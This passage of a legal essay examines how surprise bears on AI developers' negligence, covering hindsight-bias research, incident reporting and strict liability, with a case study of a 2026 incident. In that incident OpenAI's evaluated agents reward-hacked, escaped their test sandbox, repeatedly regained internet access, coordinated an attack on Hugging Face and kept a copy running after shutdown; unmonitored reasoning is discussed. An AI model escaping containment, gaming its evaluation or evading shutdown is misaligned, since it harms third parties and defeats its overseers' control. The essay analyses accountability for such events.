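In a lawsuit this becomes a question of causation, because the plaintiff must show that the missing test would have made a difference. According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil thinks this may be difficult with systems as opaque as AI models. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the requirement when the defendant's carelessness is clear. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) concerned a woman who had received twice the maximum dose of a drug. A federal appeals court decided that courts could infer that a careless act caused an accident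 if the act was careless because it made that kind of accident more likely. This inference is reasonable when a developer skipped a test aimed at the failure that occurred, but harsh when the test was a general one that rarely finds anything.

A developer that looked for problems and found none may still have been negligent in some other way. Ramakrishnan cites an English judge's remark, in a 1951 case about a stray cricket ball, that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Similarly, a developer that knows its tests are unreliable may be careless to release a model without limiting what the model can access.

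Outsiders have only the company's word that it was surprised, though people tend to accept this third premise without question. A company has a reason to claim surprise in a press statement whether or not it is true, because admitting that it knew about the problem would look worse. Companies seem to rely on this claim less in court. Ramakrishnan looked for AI developers who had answered a lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The developers who had been sued all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that admitted releasing a dangerous model whose risks it could not reduce would expose itself to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

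### How much surprise proves

Since the premises are only sometimes true, surprise can at most change the probability that a developer was careless. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If C means that the developer was careless and S that the failure surprised it, then

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 developers have each suffered a failure, and that 300 of them had been careless. In this example, the failures surprised 95% of the careful developers, because they had already fixed most of the problems they foresaw. They surprised only 60% of the careless developers, because the rest had known about the problem and left it alone.

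For 5% of the careful developers and 50% of the careless ones, the surprise involved a documented hazard, meaning one that a competent search of published work or the company's own records would have found.

| What we learn about the developer | Careless | Careful | Chance it was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it suffered a failure | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The failure surprised it | 180 | 665 | 21% |
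| The failure did not surprise it | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| A documented hazard surprised it | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| An undocumented hazard surprised it | 30 | 630 | 5% |

Surprise alone makes carelessness slightly less likely, because careful developers suffer few failures that they foresaw. A developer that expected the failure and let it happen looks much worse. But surprise at a documented hazard is strong evidence of carelessness, because it seldom happens to developers who search properly. This applies to the owners of T2 Laboratories, because the reaction had already run out of control in one of their own batches. Surprise counts in the developer's favour if nobody had documented the hazard, as in what Downer calls an epistemic accident.

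The result also depends on how common carelessness was among developers to begin with. If only 10% had been careless, surprise at a documented hazard would raise the chance that a particular developer was careless to about 53%, which barely meets the more-likely-than-not standard in a negligence case. A plaintiff would still want other evidence, such as a cancelled test.

### Res ipsa loquitur and wilful blindness

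Courts infer carelessness from some accidents, even when the plaintiff cannot show what the defendant did wrong. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The name comes from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel fell from an upper floor of a flour dealer's building onto a man in the street. Nobody could explain why it fell, but the court reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of buildings unless someone is careless, and left it to the dealer to prove otherwise.

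Ramakrishnan describes two American versions of the rule. The older one requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. The newer one asks whether this type of accident ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. Lior thinks a court could reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the car's data.

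Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule for AI models that clearly malfunction, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by violating a clear expectation about safety. The plaintiff could then take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan reasons that such a malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have detected the risk, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

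These are the same two alternatives as in the argument from surprise, but Ramakrishnan infers them from what the model did, so it doesn't matter whether the developer expected it. One weakness of the proposal is that nobody has enough experience with carefully built AI agents to know how often they misbehave, whereas everyone in 1863 had seen plenty of barrels stay where they were. A model that holds a billion conversations may do something terrible in one of them even if its developer was careful. The inference is more convincing if the behaviour recurs or a short test can reproduce it. The developer could also respond with its test records, which the plaintiff usually lacks.

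In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court treated the company as having known about the competitor's patent.

An AI developer would probably meet the test for wilful blindness if its managers strongly suspected that a model could escape from its test environment and cancelled the experiment that would have confirmed whether it could. A developer that never thought of the danger would not meet the test, however careless it was. The argument from surprise therefore does not apply to a wilfully blind developer, which only pretends to be surprised. A plaintiff in a negligence case does not have to prove wilful blindness,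 though doing so could help to justify punitive damages.

### Hindsight bias

All of this assumes that a court can tell, after the accident, which hazards a careful developer would have found beforehand. Psychologists have good evidence that people are bad at this, because once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable all along. Denning warned against this bias in *Roe*.

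*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a short account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only that four outcomes were possible. Each of the other four groups also read that a particular outcome had happened, and for three of these groups this was false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome from the information in the account.

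English-speaking students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like this across four events, and people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This approximately doubled the odds. The effect on the odds tended to be largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, which puts a developer defending itself over a freak accident at a disadvantage.

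Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people thought were important. People told that the British had won gave much more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from their defeats than did people told that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, after an accident, one ignored warning in a developer's files can seem to matter far more than hundreds of others about problems that never happened.

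In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it, which is what courts ask of jurors. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others had known.

Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested hindsight bias in a negligence case. The 76 Stanford undergraduates in the study heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city whose new drawbridge could trap ice or debris in winter and cause a flood. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Under Learned Hand's formula, the city should therefore have hired the operator if the chance of a preventable flood was more than 10% a year.

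One group heard the case presented as a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard it presented as a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent in not hiring the operator. The evidence was almost identical, and the judge told those hearing the trial to use only what the city had known when it made its decision.

| Group | Chose the operator, or found the city liable |
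|---|---|
| Planning meeting, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

So most people in the trials condemned a decision that three-quarters of the planning group had made. In the last group, the judge also warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked people to imagine how events could have turned out differently, but this had almost no effect.

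The experiment was small, and its participants were students who did not discuss the case as a jury would. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has to prove the case, which may have made the effect larger. But they point out that most civil cases settle before trial, so individual lawyers and clients often decide what a claim is worth without a jury.

Later studies of hindsight bias have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 study, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues), concluded that Fischhoff's study had low replicability.

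The legal experiments are more relevant here, and they mostly support Kamin and Rachlinski. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 people in total. When an action had led to harm, people thought the harm had been more probable and were more inclined to call the action negligent. Legal training does not seem to remove this bias, since Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a 2016 article that found it in judges.

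A bias of this size could change the outcome of many cases. The software company in the earlier example could reasonably skip a $60,000 code review because a 1% chance of a break-in made its expected loss only $50,000. If hindsight led a jury to put that chance at 2%, the expected loss would appear to be $100,000, and skipping the review would seem careless. The doubling is a rough guess, since Fischhoff did not test outcomes as unlikely as 1%.

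Hindsight also weakens the case against developers who were surprised by a documented hazard. Suppose a court wrongly decides that another 20% of the careful developers should have found the hazard, because the warning signs now seem obvious. The group that seems to have missed a documented hazard would then contain 175 careful developers and 150 careless ones, so the chance that a member of the group was careless would fall from 81% to 46%.

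Courts should still give outcomes some weight. If a bridge falls down on its first day, that is evidence that someone designed or built it badly. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticises courts for being inconsistent about whether such evidence is relevant. But courts should not count a failure twice. The 30% in the example already takes the failure into account, because it is the share of careless developers among those that had suffered one.

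### Judging from dated records

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to work. Conklin (2022) notes in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* that attempts to find effective remedies have largely failed. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss the more drastic idea of splitting the trial so that the jury judges the precautions before it learns what happened. They doubt that this is practical, because jurors would guess from the trial itself that there had been an accident.

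It might be easier to keep an expert witness from learning about the failure. The expert could read only documents dated before it, mixed with similar files from developers that had no failure, and say which hazards each developer should have investigated. If the expert identifies the relevant hazard without knowing about the failure, the plaintiff has good evidence that the hazard was foreseeable.

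This would be hard to do for a famous accident, since the expert would recognise it. The lawyers would also have to hand over complete files, because picking ten warnings out of a thousand emails would reintroduce the bias. If a developer kept no records, the expert would have nothing to read, so a court would need to count missing records against a company that should have kept them.

### If admitting surprise is costly

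Using records in this way gives companies a reason not to create them. A developer's test reports may help prove that it was careful, but they may also show that it knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan warns that this could discourage AI developers from investigating risks that few others can study. Kierans and colleagues, however, argue that better documentation can improve safety and reduce developers' costs. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can encourage stronger testing, as he thinks it has in computer security.

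Experience with data breaches suggests that the worry is justified. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often take charge after a breach, partly because courts usually cannot order disclosure of confidential communications with a lawyer. In 2020, outside lawyers directed 49% of CrowdStrike's investigations. Lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly ask them not to write a final report.

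A court decision seems to have made this worse. After thieves stole the data of 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give the plaintiffs its investigators' report. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that lawyers responded by restricting written reports even further. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that some lawyers also intervene before any breach, and told researchers they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities. Interviews cannot show how many later attacks resulted from this, but a company is less likely to fix weaknesses if it never receives recommendations for doing so.

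Secrecy also makes it harder for others to anticipate failures. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that most companies did not have to report cyberattacks and kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Insurers therefore had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI and favour compulsory incident reporting.

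### Protecting reports and repairs

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that pilots, air traffic controllers and others could report mistakes and dangers in confidence. NASA runs it because it has no power to punish the people who report. It removes the names and passes on the lessons. If someone broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

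AI developers could use a similar reporting system for near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to get around its restrictions. But only a few companies build the most powerful models, so readers might easily guess which company an anonymous report was about. Pilots also have a stronger personal reason to report dangers than AI developers do, because they are on the plane. The aviation system protects people who report from action by the regulator, but not from lawsuits by injured passengers.

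Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. If a software company starts releasing its updates in stages after an outage, a plaintiff cannot cite the change as proof of negligence. The plaintiff may still cite it for other purposes, such as showing that staged releases were feasible if the company denies it.

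Rule 407 protects the repair, but many courts do not extend it to the investigation that led to the repair. Companies therefore have a reason to fix problems without recording why, much as Schwarcz and colleagues found. They propose making material from the response to an attack confidential and, in exchange, requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence about it. A similar rule could protect a developer's admission that a failure surprised it. Courts would lose little, because surprise alone is weak evidence, and plaintiffs could still use warnings and test results from before the accident.

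None of these protections rewards a developer for looking for problems before anything has gone wrong. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that lost a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. Ramakrishnan doubts that changing liability rules would be enough, and also wants the law to require investigation before anyone is hurt, with outsiders checking the work. Many of the outside experts who test AI models used to work for the companies that make them, and they can only test a model if its developer lets them. They would probably need a legal right of access before they could criticise a developer freely.

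## OpenAI and the breach of Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since published a detailed account of what its staff saw in the weeks before, which gives more evidence than usual about whether the company should have expected the breach. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI was careless.

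Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that it missed, so the earlier dates are probably right, but there may have been other warnings.

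### The warnings and OpenAI's decisions

The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from a timeline that Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, compiled from the published reports:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed such access at about this time, and the work continued. |
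| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. Staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | Security staff found that agents had compromised an internal service, and began repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the evaluations. |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing who was responsible. |
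| 19 and 20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found that its own models were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role. |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the on-call staff traced the alert to agents in the evaluation. The models were being tested on how well they could hack, so the staff may have expected some suspicious activity, which would help explain the decision of 27 June. But unexpected activity is also most likely to hurt somebody during a hacking test.

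OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May. This helps explain their decision, but it is a weaker excuse for the company, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. Courts are less willing to combine pieces of information held by different employees. The British regulator criticised Capita partly because a business unit that found a security problem did not necessarily tell the others.

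OpenAI's decision to resume work on 7 July is the hardest to defend. It had repaired the damage it knew about, but its leaders did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had regained access to the internet. The operators of the Comet airliner similarly resumed flights before anyone had explained the first crash.

Learned Hand's formula gives a rough idea of what a longer pause was worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the evaluations for another two weeks would have cost OpenAI $1 million and prevented a break-in that caused $50 million of damage. The pause would have been worthwhile if the chance of such a break-in was above 2%. A manager who knew only about the compromised internal service might have put the chance lower than that, but it would have been hard to do so knowing that agents had also been getting onto the internet since May.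 A pause also delays research into what the models can do, which has some value for safety. But the model that drove the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customers were waiting for it.

OpenAI seems to have been sincerely surprised. According to Forlini, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. After discovering that its own models were responsible, it took several days to stop them all. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July. The delay suggests that OpenAI had not prepared for such a breach, though it doesn't show that the breach was foreseeable.

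### What OpenAI has conceded

On 26 August OpenAI wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, published the same day, used "could" instead, as Axios quotes it. The difference would matter in a negligence case. "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, but by writing "should" OpenAI came close to admitting that it did not take reasonable care. However, OpenAI wrote both sentences after it knew the outcome, and hindsight bias may affect defendants as well as juries.

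More damagingly, OpenAI concedes that it used automated monitoring of its models' reasoning on much of its other work but not on this evaluation. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that stop models from hacking, since they would have spoiled a test of hacking ability, but that reason does not apply to monitoring.

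A company can hardly argue that it could not afford a precaution it uses elsewhere. The estimate is weaker evidence that monitoring would have prevented the breach, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour, and the version available in July might have missed it. Staff had also seen an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so a plaintiff would have to show that they would have reacted differently to another alert.

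### What was new and what was not

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". This is partly right, because the models used a flaw that the software's maker had not known about, and the scale was new. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that this was the first very big example of a highly capable model harming a third party in this way.

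This kind of event was familiar, however. In April 2026 a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and then send a message. The model did so, and then went further than asked. The day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted something on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED also quotes Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, who had worked there on what happens when models become good enough to cheat by exploiting the infrastructure around them.

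This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, which means earning a good score by a method the developer did not intend. OpenAI writes that AI systems have done it for at least a decade, and that it was a primary cause of the breach. The models were trying to do well on an evaluation that included tasks none of OpenAI's models had solved. A developer could therefore expect them to look for shortcuts, although most earlier shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website, had not harmed outsiders.

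OpenAI's agents may also have attacked outsiders before July. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint that lists a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. This incident became public only after the Hugging Face breach. It has not been established that OpenAI knew about it in May. If it did, its claim of surprise would be much weaker. If it did not, a plaintiff could ask whether a reasonable search of OpenAI's records after the first warning would have revealed the attack.

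### Whether people had predicted it

The Harvard computer scientist James Mickens said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that researchers in computer security and AI safety had long recognised that models might escape from test environments. His own group had published a paper the year before on making such escapes harder.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the breach as the first security incident he felt "viscerally". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Altman had read the literature on AI risk, and that such an event should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation".

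General predictions like these are not enough to prove negligence. Someone who warns for years that a model will eventually escape may well be right, but a manager cannot tell from the warning which test to stop. Mickens also recalls that as recently as 2025 some people dismissed such work as guarding against a "sci-fi eventuality".

But a court would probably compare OpenAI with the asbestos manufacturers in *Borel*, who had to know their product as well as an expert would. A company that builds some of the world's most capable models, and tests how well they hack, could not reasonably be unaware of a danger that its own security staff had studied. The predictions show that OpenAI should have taken the events of May and June seriously as the first signs of trouble.

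### Whether it was an ordinary failure of control

The law professor Kate Klonick thinks the breach was less exotic than OpenAI made it sound. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the company described "its own control failure in the register of awe". In her view, OpenAI turned an apology into something like an advertisement by emphasising how capable and persistent the models were, though she does not accuse it of staging the breach. She worries that lawmakers who accept this account will regulate powerful machines when they should be regulating companies that cut corners.

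Klonick wrote a week after OpenAI's announcement, when outsiders knew little about what had gone wrong. One of the experts she quotes, Jake Williams, made clear that he only suspected a control failure. Her conclusion that "someone left the door open" is a little unfair, because the models got through by using a flaw nobody had known about. But the August reports supported her broader point, because they showed that OpenAI's staff had seen agents outside their containment in May.

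Nguyen and colleagues, who had those reports when they wrote in November, argue that the events were "not unforeseeable". They object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word focuses the investigation on the models' behaviour, when people chose the goals and safeguards and decided when to restart. They think investigators who begin with the model risk supplying the company with a defence.

Their timeline is strong evidence for this, but some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a warning by OpenAI's researchers that attackers would soon use groups of agents deliberately, but the researchers gave it at a conference in August, so it cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July. They also write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the breach inevitable, though it does not show that control would have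 been easy.

Anthropic gave a much more ordinary explanation for its own incidents. In July it disclosed that three of its models had hacked real systems during routine security tests. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* reports that Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator, which had left the models with internet access. Mickens's interviewer summarised the explanation as human error.

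Human error is not a defence to negligence, since most negligence consists of it, but it does not prove negligence either, because careful people sometimes make mistakes. Anthropic's explanation makes it hard to argue that the cause was unforeseeable, as anyone who runs such tests can expect somebody to get a setting wrong eventually. Robert Costello, a technology executive, told Axios that he would expect leading AI companies to set the standard for "designing systems that assume human error". OpenAI can at least point to an unknown flaw, but Anthropic would have to show that it had checked its evaluator's arrangements as carefully as the danger required.

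Other commentators think accidents like this are bound to happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows Perrow's term and compares the breach with the Morris worm. The worm led to a national computer emergency team, which began with four part-time workers and took years to become effective. The essay argues that society should expect and "even welcome" such incidents, because an accident that does fairly little harm helps people prepare for deliberate attacks. It warns that a reflexive ban on certain experiments would slow progress without making anyone safer.

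The historical point is good, and OpenAI's disclosures have probably helped other companies. But the breach does not fit Perrow's theory very well, because OpenAI had more than six weeks to intervene between the first warning and the breach. An accident can also be instructive and still result from negligence. People learned a lot about network security from Morris's worm, and a jury still convicted him. In this case, Hugging Face bore much of the harm, while everyone else could learn from the breach without suffering it.

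### AB 316 and the first lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

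LASST did not own the computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and has to show its own injury. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. LASST is asking for a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's systems without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages.

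Such an order would largely repeat what the law already requires, and OpenAI may object that it is too vague, as LabMD successfully did. The proposed ban clearly defines the result OpenAI must avoid, but does not specify when to stop a test.

The complaint relies on a California law known as AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

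AB 316 bars OpenAI from arguing that it should escape liability because the agents acted on their own, a defence that would otherwise have been available even for entirely predictable behaviour. But the law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault, so OpenAI may still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agents to break into another company.

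The law also does not relieve LASST of proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The complaint alleges that the agents knew they lacked permission, and some of them did write that their conduct was unethical or probably unauthorised. But a court would have to decide whether an agent's reasoning counts as the company's knowledge, and the wording of AB 316 does not settle this. LASST could instead rely on what OpenAI's employees knew. By 7 July some of them knew that agents had reached the internet, and others knew that agents had compromised an internal system. The published record does not show that anyone knew the agents would attack Hugging Face. It also does not show wilful blindness, which would require that someone strongly suspected this and avoided finding out.

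A negligence claim would be easier to prove on this point, because it would be enough to show that OpenAI failed to recognise an obvious danger. Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, but it might have to overcome the economic loss rule if it lost only money and staff time. LASST's separate claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair may also depend less on what anyone knew.

### The state and federal response

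California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the breach and sued it on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). This does not answer the allegation that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, though it may be a fair complaint about enforcement, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

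By early November, Nguyen and colleagues had counted inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general. Alabama, California, Florida and Montana were also pursuing OpenAI separately. The Federal Trade Commission is examining several AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the breach, and in September asked the court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

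None of this is a finding that OpenAI was negligent. "Entirely foreseeable" is an allegation by a party to a lawsuit, and LASST's claims about what OpenAI knew are also allegations. OpenAI's admissions are stronger evidence because they count against the company, but no court has tested them yet. Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

Investigators might have learned about the earlier warnings sooner if the law had required OpenAI to report them. California's law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. But according to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. By contrast, OSHA's process safety rule requires chemical companies to start investigating a serious near miss within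 48 hours.

### Which kind of surprise it was

OpenAI's leaders probably did not expect the breach, as their message to Hugging Face on 17 July suggests. That alone does not clear them of negligence, just as it did not clear Menlove when his haystack caught fire.

Some people in the field had expected such an event, contrary to the claim that nobody had. Researchers had published work on how to prevent it, OpenAI had employed someone to think about it, and Anthropic had seen a model break out of an isolated system in April. Hugging Face announced the breach before it knew who was responsible, and wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Many of those forecasts may have been about criminals using AI agents, but the predictions that Mickens and Alexander describe were about a developer losing control of its own agents.

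It also seems likely that a modest inquiry would have revealed the danger. It might not have revealed the particular flaw, which even the software's maker had missed. But OpenAI reports that its models found other vulnerabilities in the same software during the review after the breach. Asking them to look beforehand might have taken little effort, though they might not have found the right one. OpenAI needed only to ask why agents that were supposed to have no internet access kept getting it, and to keep the evaluation stopped until it knew. It could have done both without first finding the flaw.

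The evidence best supports the claim that people expected the general kind of harm but not how it would happen. The Post Office lost *Hughes* on similar facts, although nobody could have predicted the explosion. If the agents had reached Hugging Face in May, without any earlier sign of trouble, OpenAI could have argued more plausibly that its test environment was as secure as a careful expert would have made it. But by 7 July OpenAI had seen that environment fail, and leaving the test switched off would have protected Hugging Face.

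## Liability for harm that no one could foresee

When a failure is an unavoidable surprise, nobody has been careless, but somebody still has to bear the loss. Negligence law leaves the loss with the victim, as in *Blyth*. Making a careful developer pay seems unfair, but the victim was careful too and usually had less to gain from the activity. Strict liability moves the loss to whoever caused it. It applies mainly to unusually dangerous activities and to defective products, and in both areas judges have found it hard to decide liability without considering whether the harm was foreseeable.

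### Unusually dangerous activities

The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). In the 1860s John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired engineers and contractors to build a reservoir. They came across disused mine shafts and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable. It approved the rule, stated by Justice Blackburn in the court below, that someone who collects on their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

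American courts developed a broader version for abnormally dangerous activities. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets two conditions:

1. The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. The activity is not one of common usage.

Blasting with dynamite meets both. Driving arguably meets the first, but so many people drive that it fails the second.

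The word "foreseeable" in the first condition means that people must have been able to recognise that the activity was dangerous, even if they could not have said how the accident would happen. Section 20 covers known dangers that care cannot remove, so it does not help the victims when an activity that everyone reasonably believed was harmless turns out to be deadly.

The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their kittens. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is considered dangerous due to flying debris and shaking ground, not because it might frighten nervous animals such as mink.

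English judges imposed a similar limit in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). A tannery near Cambridge used the solvent PCE to remove grease from pelts. Until 1976 its workers regularly spilled small amounts when tipping drums into the machines, at least 1,000 gallons in total. The solvent seeped through the floor into the chalk below and travelled 1.3 miles to a borehole that supplied the public with drinking water. The water company discovered it in 1983, after it began testing for such chemicals because of new European standards. The company had to find another source, at a cost of nearly £1 million.

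The trial judge found that a reasonable supervisor at the tannery in 1976 would not have expected the spills to reach the borehole, and at most might have worried that fumes from a large spill would overcome somebody. The House of Lords held that the rule in *Rylands* covers only damage of a foreseeable type, so the water company recovered nothing. Lord Goff thought that storing so much solvent was almost a classic non-natural use of land, so the claim failed only on foreseeability. If the type of damage had been foreseeable, the tannery would have been strictly liable and would have had to pay however carefully it had handled the drums. Lord Goff preferred to leave anything stricter to Parliament, which can specify the activities it wants to cover.

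In the American case *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), the danger was foreseeable. In January 1979 the chemical company American Cyanamid shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is toxic and flammable, in a railway tank car. The car leaked about a quarter of its load in a yard near Chicago, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes for several hours. The yard's operator had to spend $981,022.75 on decontamination and sued Cyanamid under strict liability.

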